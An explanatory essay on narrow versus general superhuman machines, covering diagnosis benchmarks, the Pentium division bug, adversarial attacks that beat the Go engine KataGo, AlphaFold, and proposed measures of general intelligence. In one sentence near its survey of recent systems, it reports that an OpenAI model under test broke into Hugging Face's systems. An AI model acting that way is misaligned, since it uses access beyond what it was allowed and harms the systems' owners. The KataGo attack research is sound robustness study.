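# Narrow and General Superhuman Machines, and Whether Humanity Is Ready for the General Kind

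## What it means for a machine to outperform people

Machines have done some kinds of mental work better than people for most of a century. Electronic calculators do arithmetic faster and more accurately than any accountant. Chess programs beat every grandmaster. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins, which can take a laboratory months or years to work out by experiment. These machines are narrow, meaning that each one beats the best people at a single task or family of tasks but cannot extend itself to others.

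General systems perform a wide range of cognitive tasks, including tasks that nobody built them for. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, for example, learn from enormous quantities of text, and the same model can draft contracts, write software and discuss symptoms. Developers are trying to make these models better than people at nearly all cognitive work, and people disagree about whether humanity is ready for that. A common reply is that society coped when calculators took over arithmetic, so it will cope with this too. People who say this are treating "machines outperform people" as a single kind of event that has already happened several times. Whether they are right depends on what that phrase means, and it leaves a lot unspecified.

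### The four parts of the claim

A machine outperforms people when it does better than a stated group of people on a stated task, by a stated measure and under stated conditions. The measure might be the share of right answers, games won or dollars per answer. The comparison group might be typical adults, skilled professionals, the best individual alive or a large organisation such as a hospital, and a machine that beats one of these may lose badly to another. Conditions cover the time, tools and money each side gets, as well as how reliably it must succeed, because being right once in ten tries is a different achievement from being right every time.

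In everyday use, "superhuman" doesn't specify which people a machine outperforms. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes that it could mean better than the average person, the average expert, any individual, or all of humanity put together. "Human-level" is similarly ambiguous. Researchers usually test for it with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) observes that the result depends on which benchmark they chose and which people they recruited, often a small group who happened to be available. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to report their human experts' areas of expertise, the experts' scores and the uncertainty in those scores, and how the experts' test differed from the machine's.

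Calculators outperform people at arithmetic by such a large margin that the claim holds for almost any choice of group, measure or conditions. In the essay *Rise of the Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the rare people with a gift for mental calculation are perhaps 100 times as fast as the average person, and that computers are millions or billions of times as fast. Computers are therefore still at least ten thousand times as fast as the prodigies, and giving the prodigies pencil and paper would not change the result. This makes the calculator a slightly misleading first example, because most claims about AI depend more on who is compared, what is measured and under what conditions.

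### One claim, taken apart

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses illness, in the journal *Science*. MAI-DxO was right about 83% of the time, compared with 22% for generalist doctors. These figures are the basis for the headline of the news report *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026).

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built the test from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The person or machine being tested gets two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file releases each finding only on request. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against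 the leading diagnosis while another objects to expensive tests.

The doctors who scored 22% worked without reference materials. Doctors who could look things up scored 36.1%, so the machine's 83.2% was about 2.3 times their score, not four times. Real doctors have books and the internet, so 36.1% is the fairer number. The 2025 version compared the machine only with a group who scored 20%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) counts that result among the places where AI has passed an expert baseline, but notes that those doctors had no search. Such conditions matter because, as *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) explains, a poor score may reflect how the test was given more than what the person or machine can do. The machine's score could also have been inflated, because the cases were in print and a language model might have been trained on them. Nori and colleagues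 held back the 56 newest cases partly to check for that.

The gap was smaller, though still wide, on 325 records of emergency patients, a more ordinary mix of illness, where the machine scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. The result can reverse when the task is further from written cases. The Decoder, in *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*, describes a different medical system that scored 73.3% on 600 questions about medicines, against 61.3% for primary care doctors with reference books. In simulated video consultations, with doctors acting as the patients, experienced physicians beat this system, especially at catching warning signs and conducting physical examinations.

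Whether a machine outperforms people also depends on the measure. In Microsoft's test, a diagnosis counts as right if another language model gives it at least four points out of five, meaning that the core disease is correct and treatment would stay largely the same. Doctors who regraded a sample mostly agreed with the model, and where they disagreed they usually thought it too strict. Accuracy therefore looks like a sound measure here, but a hospital would also care about cost. In the 2025 version, the doctors spent an average of $2,963 a case, while the machine spent $7,184 at its most accurate setting (85.5%) and $2,397 at a setting that got 79.9%. The machine may no longer have to spend more than doctors to reach its highest accuracy. IBTimes UK, in *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, reports that in the 2026 study the machine's tests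 cost between a half and a third of what the doctors' did, on Microsoft's estimate.

A trial of AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviewed patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic, also shows how much the choice of measure can change a result, even with the same machine and the same patients. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, the doctors' final diagnosis was first on the chatbot's list in 56% of cases and among its first seven in 90%.

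The doctors in Microsoft's study were generalists working alone. Cases this hard normally go to specialists or teams, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that neither took part. The study therefore gives no evidence about how MAI-DxO compares with the best individual diagnostician or with a hospital. It supports a narrower claim than the headline, but still a striking one, that MAI-DxO beats a generalist with reference books by 47 percentage points on hard written cases. Minor flaws in the test design seem unlikely to account for a gap that large. The result doesn't establish how the system performs with real patients, and at publication Microsoft was still preparing a hospital trial.

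### Narrow and general

Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the language model it runs on. UA.News reports that GPT-5, with a short prompt and no panel of doctors, scored 78.9% on the hard cases at an estimated $8,400 a case. Adding the panel raised the score by about four points and cut the estimated cost by roughly $3,000 a case. OpenAI did not build GPT-5 as a diagnostic machine, and the same model also writes code and translates.

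In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) calculated that the special chess chips in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did the work of an ordinary computer running at 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second). On any other task, the machine could manage only about a thousand MIPS, or one three-thousandth as much. GPT-5, by contrast, outscores doctors when it is switched from code to medicine.

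In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that machines and animals already outperform people in narrow domains. Bats read sonar better, "calculators outperform us in arithmetic, and chess programs beat us in chess". Bostrom expects the list to grow, but he thinks further and more profound issues arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote this passage in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

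The word "substitute" matters because a machine could beat people on a thousand tests and still be unable to take over one job from start to finish. A job brings in conditions, such as cost and reliability, that test scores often leave out. Bostrom accepts the premise of the calculator comparison, that machines have been superhuman at something for a long time, but rejects its conclusion. He does this by distinguishing narrow machines from general ones, and it would take a further argument to show why breadth matters so much.

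The mathematician Irving John Good made one such argument half a century earlier. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. A chess program cannot start such an explosion, because its skill at chess does not help it build chess programs.

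The current word for a general system that far outperforms people is superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called MAI-DxO a step towards "medical superintelligence", but a machine that excels in only one field does not meet this definition. Definitions also differ in whom they compare the machine with. Good compares it with the cleverest individual. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted by CBS News in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, gives as a clear example a cluster of AIs smarter than all 8 billion people together, which is a far higher bar. None of these definitions includes cost or time, but a machine that met Good's at a million dollars an answer would change much less than one that met it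 for pennies.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the level below superintelligence, a general system that does about as well as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) reserves the term for a machine that can learn anything learnable, which is a much stronger notion. The typical person is an odd yardstick, because a machine that reached that person's level at its weakest tasks would already be far above it at others. Yampolskiy imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI that cannot multiply 317 by 913, and whose creators explain that most people can't either. No real AGI would fail in that way, because any computer can use a calculator.

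### From human computers to language models

The best-known picture of machine progress comes from Moravec's 1998 article, which compares human abilities to a landscape that advancing computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. By Moravec's account, the water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, had reached the foothills by 1998, and at the same pace would cover the peaks within another half century.

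Arithmetic was once a job for people. "Computer" was originally a job title, and human computers worked out astronomical and military tables by hand. Moravec estimates that mechanical calculators had made calculation about a thousand times faster before the Second World War. Electronic computers followed in the 1940s and were called "giant brains", and pocket calculators reached the shops in the early 1970s.

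In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3.5 points to 2.5, after losing to him 4–2 in 1996. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that a machine is better than the best human player, but later programs became so much stronger that nobody now disputes it. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. AlphaFold's breakthrough came in 2020, in a blind contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet released. It competed against other programs, and its predictions were judged against the laboratory results.

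General language models reached the wider public with ChatGPT in late 2022. The following year, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on the bar exam and several other tests. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* accepts the scores but denies that they show GPT-4 can practise law, because an exam that predicts a person's other abilities may not predict a machine's. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reviewed tests of language understanding and found no real evidence that language models were superhuman, nor enough evidence to show that they weren't. Moravec's order has not held up perfectly. Machines can now converse fluently, which is surely part of social interaction, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds that people are still far ahead of robots at housework. Current systems are far above human level in some abilities and far below it in others,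 a profile the literature calls "jagged".

In December 2026 general systems outperform skilled professionals at many tasks that fit in text and have checkable answers, including medical diagnosis from written cases and mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's model Claude and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). General systems also act with little supervision. CBS News mentions a model OpenAI was testing that broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. No machine yet meets Good's definition or Bostrom's, and the experts CBS News consulted in September were split on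 how soon one might. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a range of one to ten years. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected that even matching people comprehensively would take years, if not decades. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called today's systems "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Her view is hard to reconcile with the record in medicine and mathematics if "general" covers only the work people do at a screen, but easier to defend if it includes physical tasks such as examining a patient or tidying a kitchen.

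## How narrow superhuman machines work

The designers of a calculator write down exactly what it should do. The designers of a chess engine write down the goal and leave the choice of moves to search and training. AlphaFold's designers had no usable rule for predicting a protein's shape, so they trained the program on examples. The less people can write down in advance, the harder it is to find a machine's errors and be sure they are fixed.

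### Calculators

A calculator has a full specification, an exact statement of what it should output for every input. For multiplication, the specification is one line: given *a* and *b*, output *a* × *b*. Nobody needs an expert or an experiment to check whether an answer is right.

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes 100 single-digit multiplications and roughly 100 additions. At three seconds a step, that is ten minutes of work, and a person who makes a mistake once in a thousand steps will get nearly one answer in five wrong. An ordinary processor does the same multiplication in about a billionth of a second, some 600 billion times as fast, and almost never makes a mistake. The human speed and error rate are guesses, but better estimates would hardly change the comparison.

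No manufacturer can test an arithmetic chip on every possible input. There are about 80 quintillion pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a chip that worked through a billion of them a second would need more than 2,500 years. But the rules of arithmetic specify the right answer for every input, so engineers can prove that a circuit's method always gives it. An error in that reasoning led to a famous fault in Intel's Pentium processor.

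The Pentium came out in 1993 with a faster method of division. In ordinary long division, each digit of the answer has to be exactly right before you move on. The Pentium's method allows negative digits, so the next digit can correct one that is slightly too high. For example, 29 can come out as three tens minus one. Since each digit only has to be close, the chip looks it up in a table. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, explains that five of the table's 2,048 cells held 0 instead of 2.

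Only about one random division in 9 billion reached a bad cell. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed the fault in October 1994, when 1 divided by 824,633,702,441 came out wrong on three Pentiums and right on older computers. Tim Coe, a chip designer, then used a list of divisions the Pentium got wrong to infer how it divided numbers.

The best-known failure is 4195835 divided by 3145727. The correct answer begins 1.33382 (Nicely, 2011), but *Pentium FDIV bug* gives the faulty chips' answer as 1.3337. Andrew Schulman, introducing Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, did the division on a calculator that came free with a $19.95 electronic thesaurus. Multiplying his answer by 3145727 gave 4195834.8, which is 0.2 too low because of rounding. The same check on the Pentium's answer gives a result about 256 too low.

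Engineers could also prove that the table was wrong without running any divisions. At each step the chip has a remainder *p* and a divisor *d*, and picks a digit *q* between −2 and 2. Later digits can make up for an imperfect choice only if *q* is within 2/3 of *p*/*d*. In the five bad cells *p*/*d* can be as high as 8/3, so 2 is close enough and 0 is not. The table has only 2,048 cells, so each one can be checked against a rule like this. Edelman (1996) describes a program that does this for tables of this type, though he was unsure whether it would work directly on the Pentium.

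Intel blamed a script that had dropped five entries. Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in the pattern that a mistaken boundary formula would produce. This seems to favour a mathematical error over a copying error. Intel fixed the fault by filling every unused cell with 2, which also let the engineers remove about a third of the table's circuitry.

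Intel sold faulty chips for more than a year despite the specification. But because there was a specification, nobody could argue that the wrong answer Nicely found was right. Intel argued only that the error didn't matter, and for a while it replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed the accuracy. It dropped that requirement in December, at a cost of $475 million.

### Chess and Go engines

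Programmers can't write down the right move for every chess position, so they give the engine the rules and the goal, checkmate, and have it look ahead. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side produces nearly 2 billion sequences. Almost none of these reach checkmate, so the engine stops at some depth and gives each position it has reached a score, called an evaluation. It then works backwards from these scores to choose a move, assuming the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the engine.

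Suppose one move lets the opponent choose between replies scored +1 and 0, and another lets them choose between +3 and −5. The engine plays the first move because its worst outcome is 0 rather than −5. It can reject the second as soon as it finds the −5, without looking at further replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets the engine skip most of the search. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, searched well over 100 million positions a second this way, and scored positions by combining thousands of features that its programmers had chosen, such as king safety.

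The approach failed at Go. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Go has about 250 moves per position and 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, and that whether a group of stones is safe can depend on the whole board, which makes an evaluation very hard to write by hand. AlphaGo's designers trained neural networks to evaluate positions instead. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), they trained one network to suggest moves, using 160,000 games by strong human players, and another to estimate who will win, using 30 million positions from games the program played against itself.

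AlphaGo Zero, a year later, needed no human games. A single network takes in a board position and outputs a probability *p* for each move and a forecast *v* of the result. The search then adds one position at a time. It starts from the current board and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *p* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the average forecast from earlier passes through that move, *n* is the number of those passes, *N* is the number of passes through the position as a whole and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have gone well, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has barely tried. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. Researchers count these passes as "visits", and after a set number of them the program plays the move it visited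 most.

To train the network, the program plays itself and records two things for each position: the share π of visits that each move received, and the eventual result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the forecasts towards real results. The second pulls the network's instant preferences towards the moves that it found by searching, which are usually better. The next round of games therefore starts from a stronger network. AlphaZero (2018) applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go.

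Stockfish, the leading chess engine, combines the two traditions. It still searches much as Deep Blue did, but a small neural network now evaluates the positions. Stockfish's developers say in their announcement of version 19 that they trained this network on hundreds of billions of positions, scored by a network built for Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The new version is up to 44 points stronger than the previous one on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating. A 44-point lead means winning about 56% of the points when the two play each other.

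Such an engine evaluates positions using millions of numbers that nobody chose, and there are usually no known correct answers to check its evaluations against. Some Go endgames are an exception, because a program can solve them exactly. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested KataGo, a leading Go engine, on puzzles of this kind and found that stronger networks chose better moves, but that KataGo still had trouble competing with the exact solver. In the rest of the game, the main way to find a mistake is to beat the engine.

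### The hole in KataGo's game

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, which was the strongest Go program available to the public and learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. This program, the adversary, trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, so it learned to beat that one opponent instead of learning to play Go well.

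The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by leading it to pass too early. A hand-written rule about passing stopped this, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. The researchers then trained another adversary that exploits a deeper weakness. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

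With 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is already much stronger than any person, and the adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

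KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The existing adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, which consisted of much more training on ring positions. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo trained against it. For the third, they built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, in case the weakness came from KataGo's older design, which is better at local patterns than at shapes that span the board. Each defence held against attacks it had already met but lost to newly trained ones.

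| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
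| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows can't be compared directly, because the researchers spent different amounts of computing power on each attack. The defences did increase the computing power an attack needed. Against the version that had been through nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, thousands of examples did not teach KataGo to avoid the ring reliably, while a beginner can learn to avoid it after a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may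 rarely see such rings, and when it does, both sides misjudge them in the same way.

Later work has reduced this weakness but hasn't clearly eliminated it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) added transformer layers to a conventional network and cut the original adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. But their networks were small, trained on human games, and tested against an old attack of the kind Tseng and colleagues found easy to defend against. KataGo switched to transformer networks in 2026. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but it sells Go analysis, and fewer misreadings in ordinary games would not show that the ring attack has stopped working.

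KataGo's lead in ordinary play may also be smaller than many people assumed. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start. Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values that head start at about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a person might need six stones. Shin won through solid territorial play and one well-timed fight, but he doubted that he could do it consistently.

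Intel's engineers could say exactly which cells in the Pentium's division table were wrong, and one change corrected every affected division. KataGo's developers can add examples of a known failure to its training, but they have no rule that separates good judgements from bad ones across all positions, so they cannot tell how many similar failures remain.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold takes the sequence of amino acids and outputs the position of each atom. Physics governs the folding, so there is usually a right answer, but nobody has a workable formula for it. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* explains that simulating the physics is impractical even for proteins of moderate size.

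AlphaFold instead relies on evolutionary evidence and examples. It searches databases for related proteins, many of them from other species, and lines up their sequences. These sequences hold clues to the protein's shape because, as *Starting at Go* describes, amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, even if they are far apart along the chain. To predict the shape, a neural network combines these clues with patterns from structures that laboratories have already worked out. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

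AlphaFold's predictions are checked against experiments rather than a specification. Its breakthrough came in CASP, a blind contest held every two years. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that research groups typically have three weeks to return their predictions, and that the organisers pick proteins that are harder than the average newly solved one. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.88 out of 1 on 96 targets, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. The score is the average of the shares of amino acids placed within one, two, four and eight ångströms of their experimentally determined positions. The typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.

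This is strong evidence, but it covers only proteins whose structures laboratories can determine. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that 35% of human proteins had an entry in the public database of structures, and the entry often covered only a fragment. Proteins that sit in cell membranes or have floppy stretches are among the hardest to solve. Predictions are most useful for proteins with no experimental structure, but nobody can check those predictions directly. The paper therefore calls AlphaFold's predictions "structural hypotheses".

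Some of a narrow machine's limits come from the task it was built for. AlphaFold 2 normally predicts one static shape for a protein, although many proteins work by switching between several shapes and some have no fixed shape. It also doesn't reliably predict the effect of a single mutation. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs, but only because its developers redesigned and retrained it for that.

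### What narrow machines have in common

Despite their differences, a calculator, KataGo and AlphaFold serve the same role in human work. Each takes one form of input and returns one form of output. A Go engine takes a board position and returns a move, but it cannot request information about its opponent or look up a game it lost last week.

People also supply the goal. KataGo's developer chose to reward it in training for winning under a particular set of rules, and nothing in the program can replace that goal with another. KataGo can still fail, as the ring attack shows, but its failures are limited to losing games of Go.

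AlphaZero is a fairly general method for producing narrow machines. It mastered three games, but its developers had to supply the rules of each game and train a separate network for it. The network for Go cannot play chess, so AlphaZero's success at three games does not show that a narrow machine can take up new tasks.

Finally, people decide when to use a narrow machine and what its output means. A biologist, for example, chooses whether a predicted structure is good enough to plan an experiment around. This control depends partly on how people set the machine up, because a chip divides millions of times a day with nobody watching, and an engineer can connect its output directly to a valve or a trading system. But the output goes only where someone has sent it, so people can estimate in advance how much harm a mistake would do, though they may not agree. Intel calculated that a typical Pentium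 user would get a wrong division once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold a competing chip, suggested that it could happen every few days. Although the two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, both companies were estimating how often one known operation would give a wrong answer.

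## What makes a system general, and how generality is measured

Generality is the breadth of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. It is fairly clear how to test a narrow machine, because its purpose is known: a calculator is tested on sums and AlphaFold on proteins. There is no complete list of tasks for testing a general system, because people will use it for things its developers never thought of. Researchers therefore disagree about which tasks to count, how much weight to give each and how high to set the level of performance. Their main proposals are a mathematical formula, a definition based on learning, a table of levels and a battery of psychological tests. A basic calculator, a well-educated adult and GPT-5, OpenAI's model from 2025, are rated very differently depending on which proposal is used.

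### Performance in every possible environment

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They compared definitions of intelligence by psychologists and found a common core, which they put as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula turns this into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> · *V*(π, μ)

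- π is the agent, meaning the person or machine you want to measure. It can be anything that chooses an action based on what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a job, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. It can't exceed 1.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
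- Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate.

The weight 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> halves with each extra bit in an environment's description, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 30-bit description. Some such weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence should be preferred. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simple explanations.

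In one of their example environments, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one. If they strongly favour heads, a player who learns will switch to guessing two. A calculator would never switch, because it doesn't learn from experience.

Deep Blue has the same problem as the calculator. It earns a high reward at chess and almost nothing elsewhere, and chess carries little weight. Even if the game could be described in 1,000 bits, about the length of a two-line text message, perfect play would add less than 10<sup>−300</sup> to the score. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a trivial learning program that records which actions have earned reward and usually repeats the best one. The calculator, which they don't discuss, would rank below it too.

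Legg and Hutter give no score for a person. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information, and Legg and Hutter suggest that some learning programs might not score much lower. GPT-5's score is also unknown. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, that the formula suits an agent that keeps learning throughout its life. On this view, it applies more to the method that trained a language model than to the finished model.

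Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. To know that a program is the shortest description of an environment, you have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which ones will eventually stop, so you can't always tell when you have found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. The original paper argues that a definition doesn't have to be a test. A fixed test of intelligence has the same weakness as defining a random sequence by a particular set of checks, because someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all.

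The weights are harder to defend. *K* depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Changing the language changes each length by no more than a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Genewein and colleagues also raise the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. Restricting the sum to tasks that people care about would require someone to choose the tasks, which the formula was meant to avoid.

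### Learning new skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The definition takes account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it had met before. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet argues against measuring skill alone because a developer can get high skill at almost any task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, and the resulting machine may be useless at anything else.

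By this standard, a calculator has no intelligence, because its designers built in all of its skill and it doesn't improve with practice. KataGo learns, but it needs an enormous number of games to acquire one skill. An educated adult can learn the rules of a new card game in minutes and play passably the same evening. Chollet uses people as the reference point and wants general AI systems to start with roughly the knowledge that people start with.

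GPT-5 is harder to place because it learns in two ways. Training takes a vast amount of text. Genewein and colleagues mention collections of three trillion tokens, or word fragments, which a person reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 25,000 years to finish. Once trained, a language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. The model learns extremely inefficiently if the training text counts as experience, but can seem to learn very quickly if the text counts as prior knowledge. In the second case, Chollet's comparison would require a person who started out knowing just as much. Applying Chollet's definition requires choosing how to count the text, and people who choose differently will disagree about how intelligent the same model is.

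*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Legg and Hutter had earlier raised a similar puzzle, that a child may learn faster than an adult and yet be unable to do many things. Which of them is more intelligent depends on whether you care about the capacity to learn or about what has been learned so far. For someone whose job a machine might take over, the machine's current abilities matter first, however inefficiently it learned them, and its capacity to learn matters more when the job changes.

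### Levels of performance and breadth

A more practical scheme comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate systems separately on how well they perform and on whether they are narrow or general. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues assigned these examples in September 2023:

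| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, which farms out tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
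| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues put the calculator at level 0 because they don't consider it AI. That conflicts with their first principle, which is to judge systems by what they can do and not by how they work. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, so on performance alone it belongs at level 5 with AlphaFold, which they class as "Superhuman Narrow AI". The level 0 label is therefore a weak reason to leave calculators out of an account of superhuman machines. Breadth, the table's other dimension, is a stronger reason to treat them differently from general systems.

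A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on most tasks. This rule is part of a response to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt almost anything. Morris and colleagues agree that breadth is essential but reply that a model also has to be reliably right. They rated the models of 2023 "competent" at some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but only "emerging" at most others.

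The percentiles compare a machine only with people who have the relevant skill, so to reach level 2 in English, a machine has to match the median fluent speaker. An educated adult might not reach level 2 as a generalist by this rule. A good accountant translates worse than the median translator and programs worse than the median programmer, and the same goes for most skills that take years to learn. Genewein and colleagues equate level 2 with "median human-level" performance, but for tasks that take training, the median skilled adult is a higher standard than the median adult.

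GPT-5 can't be placed with confidence either. Morris and colleagues say that an unambiguous rating would need a standard set of tasks, which they don't supply. A model that outscores generalist doctors on hard written cases is well past "emerging" at that task. Genewein and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI models were already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. Whether GPT-5 or a newer model has reached level 2 depends on what "most tasks" includes. A list filled with text problems will give a different answer from one that includes learning a job over several months.

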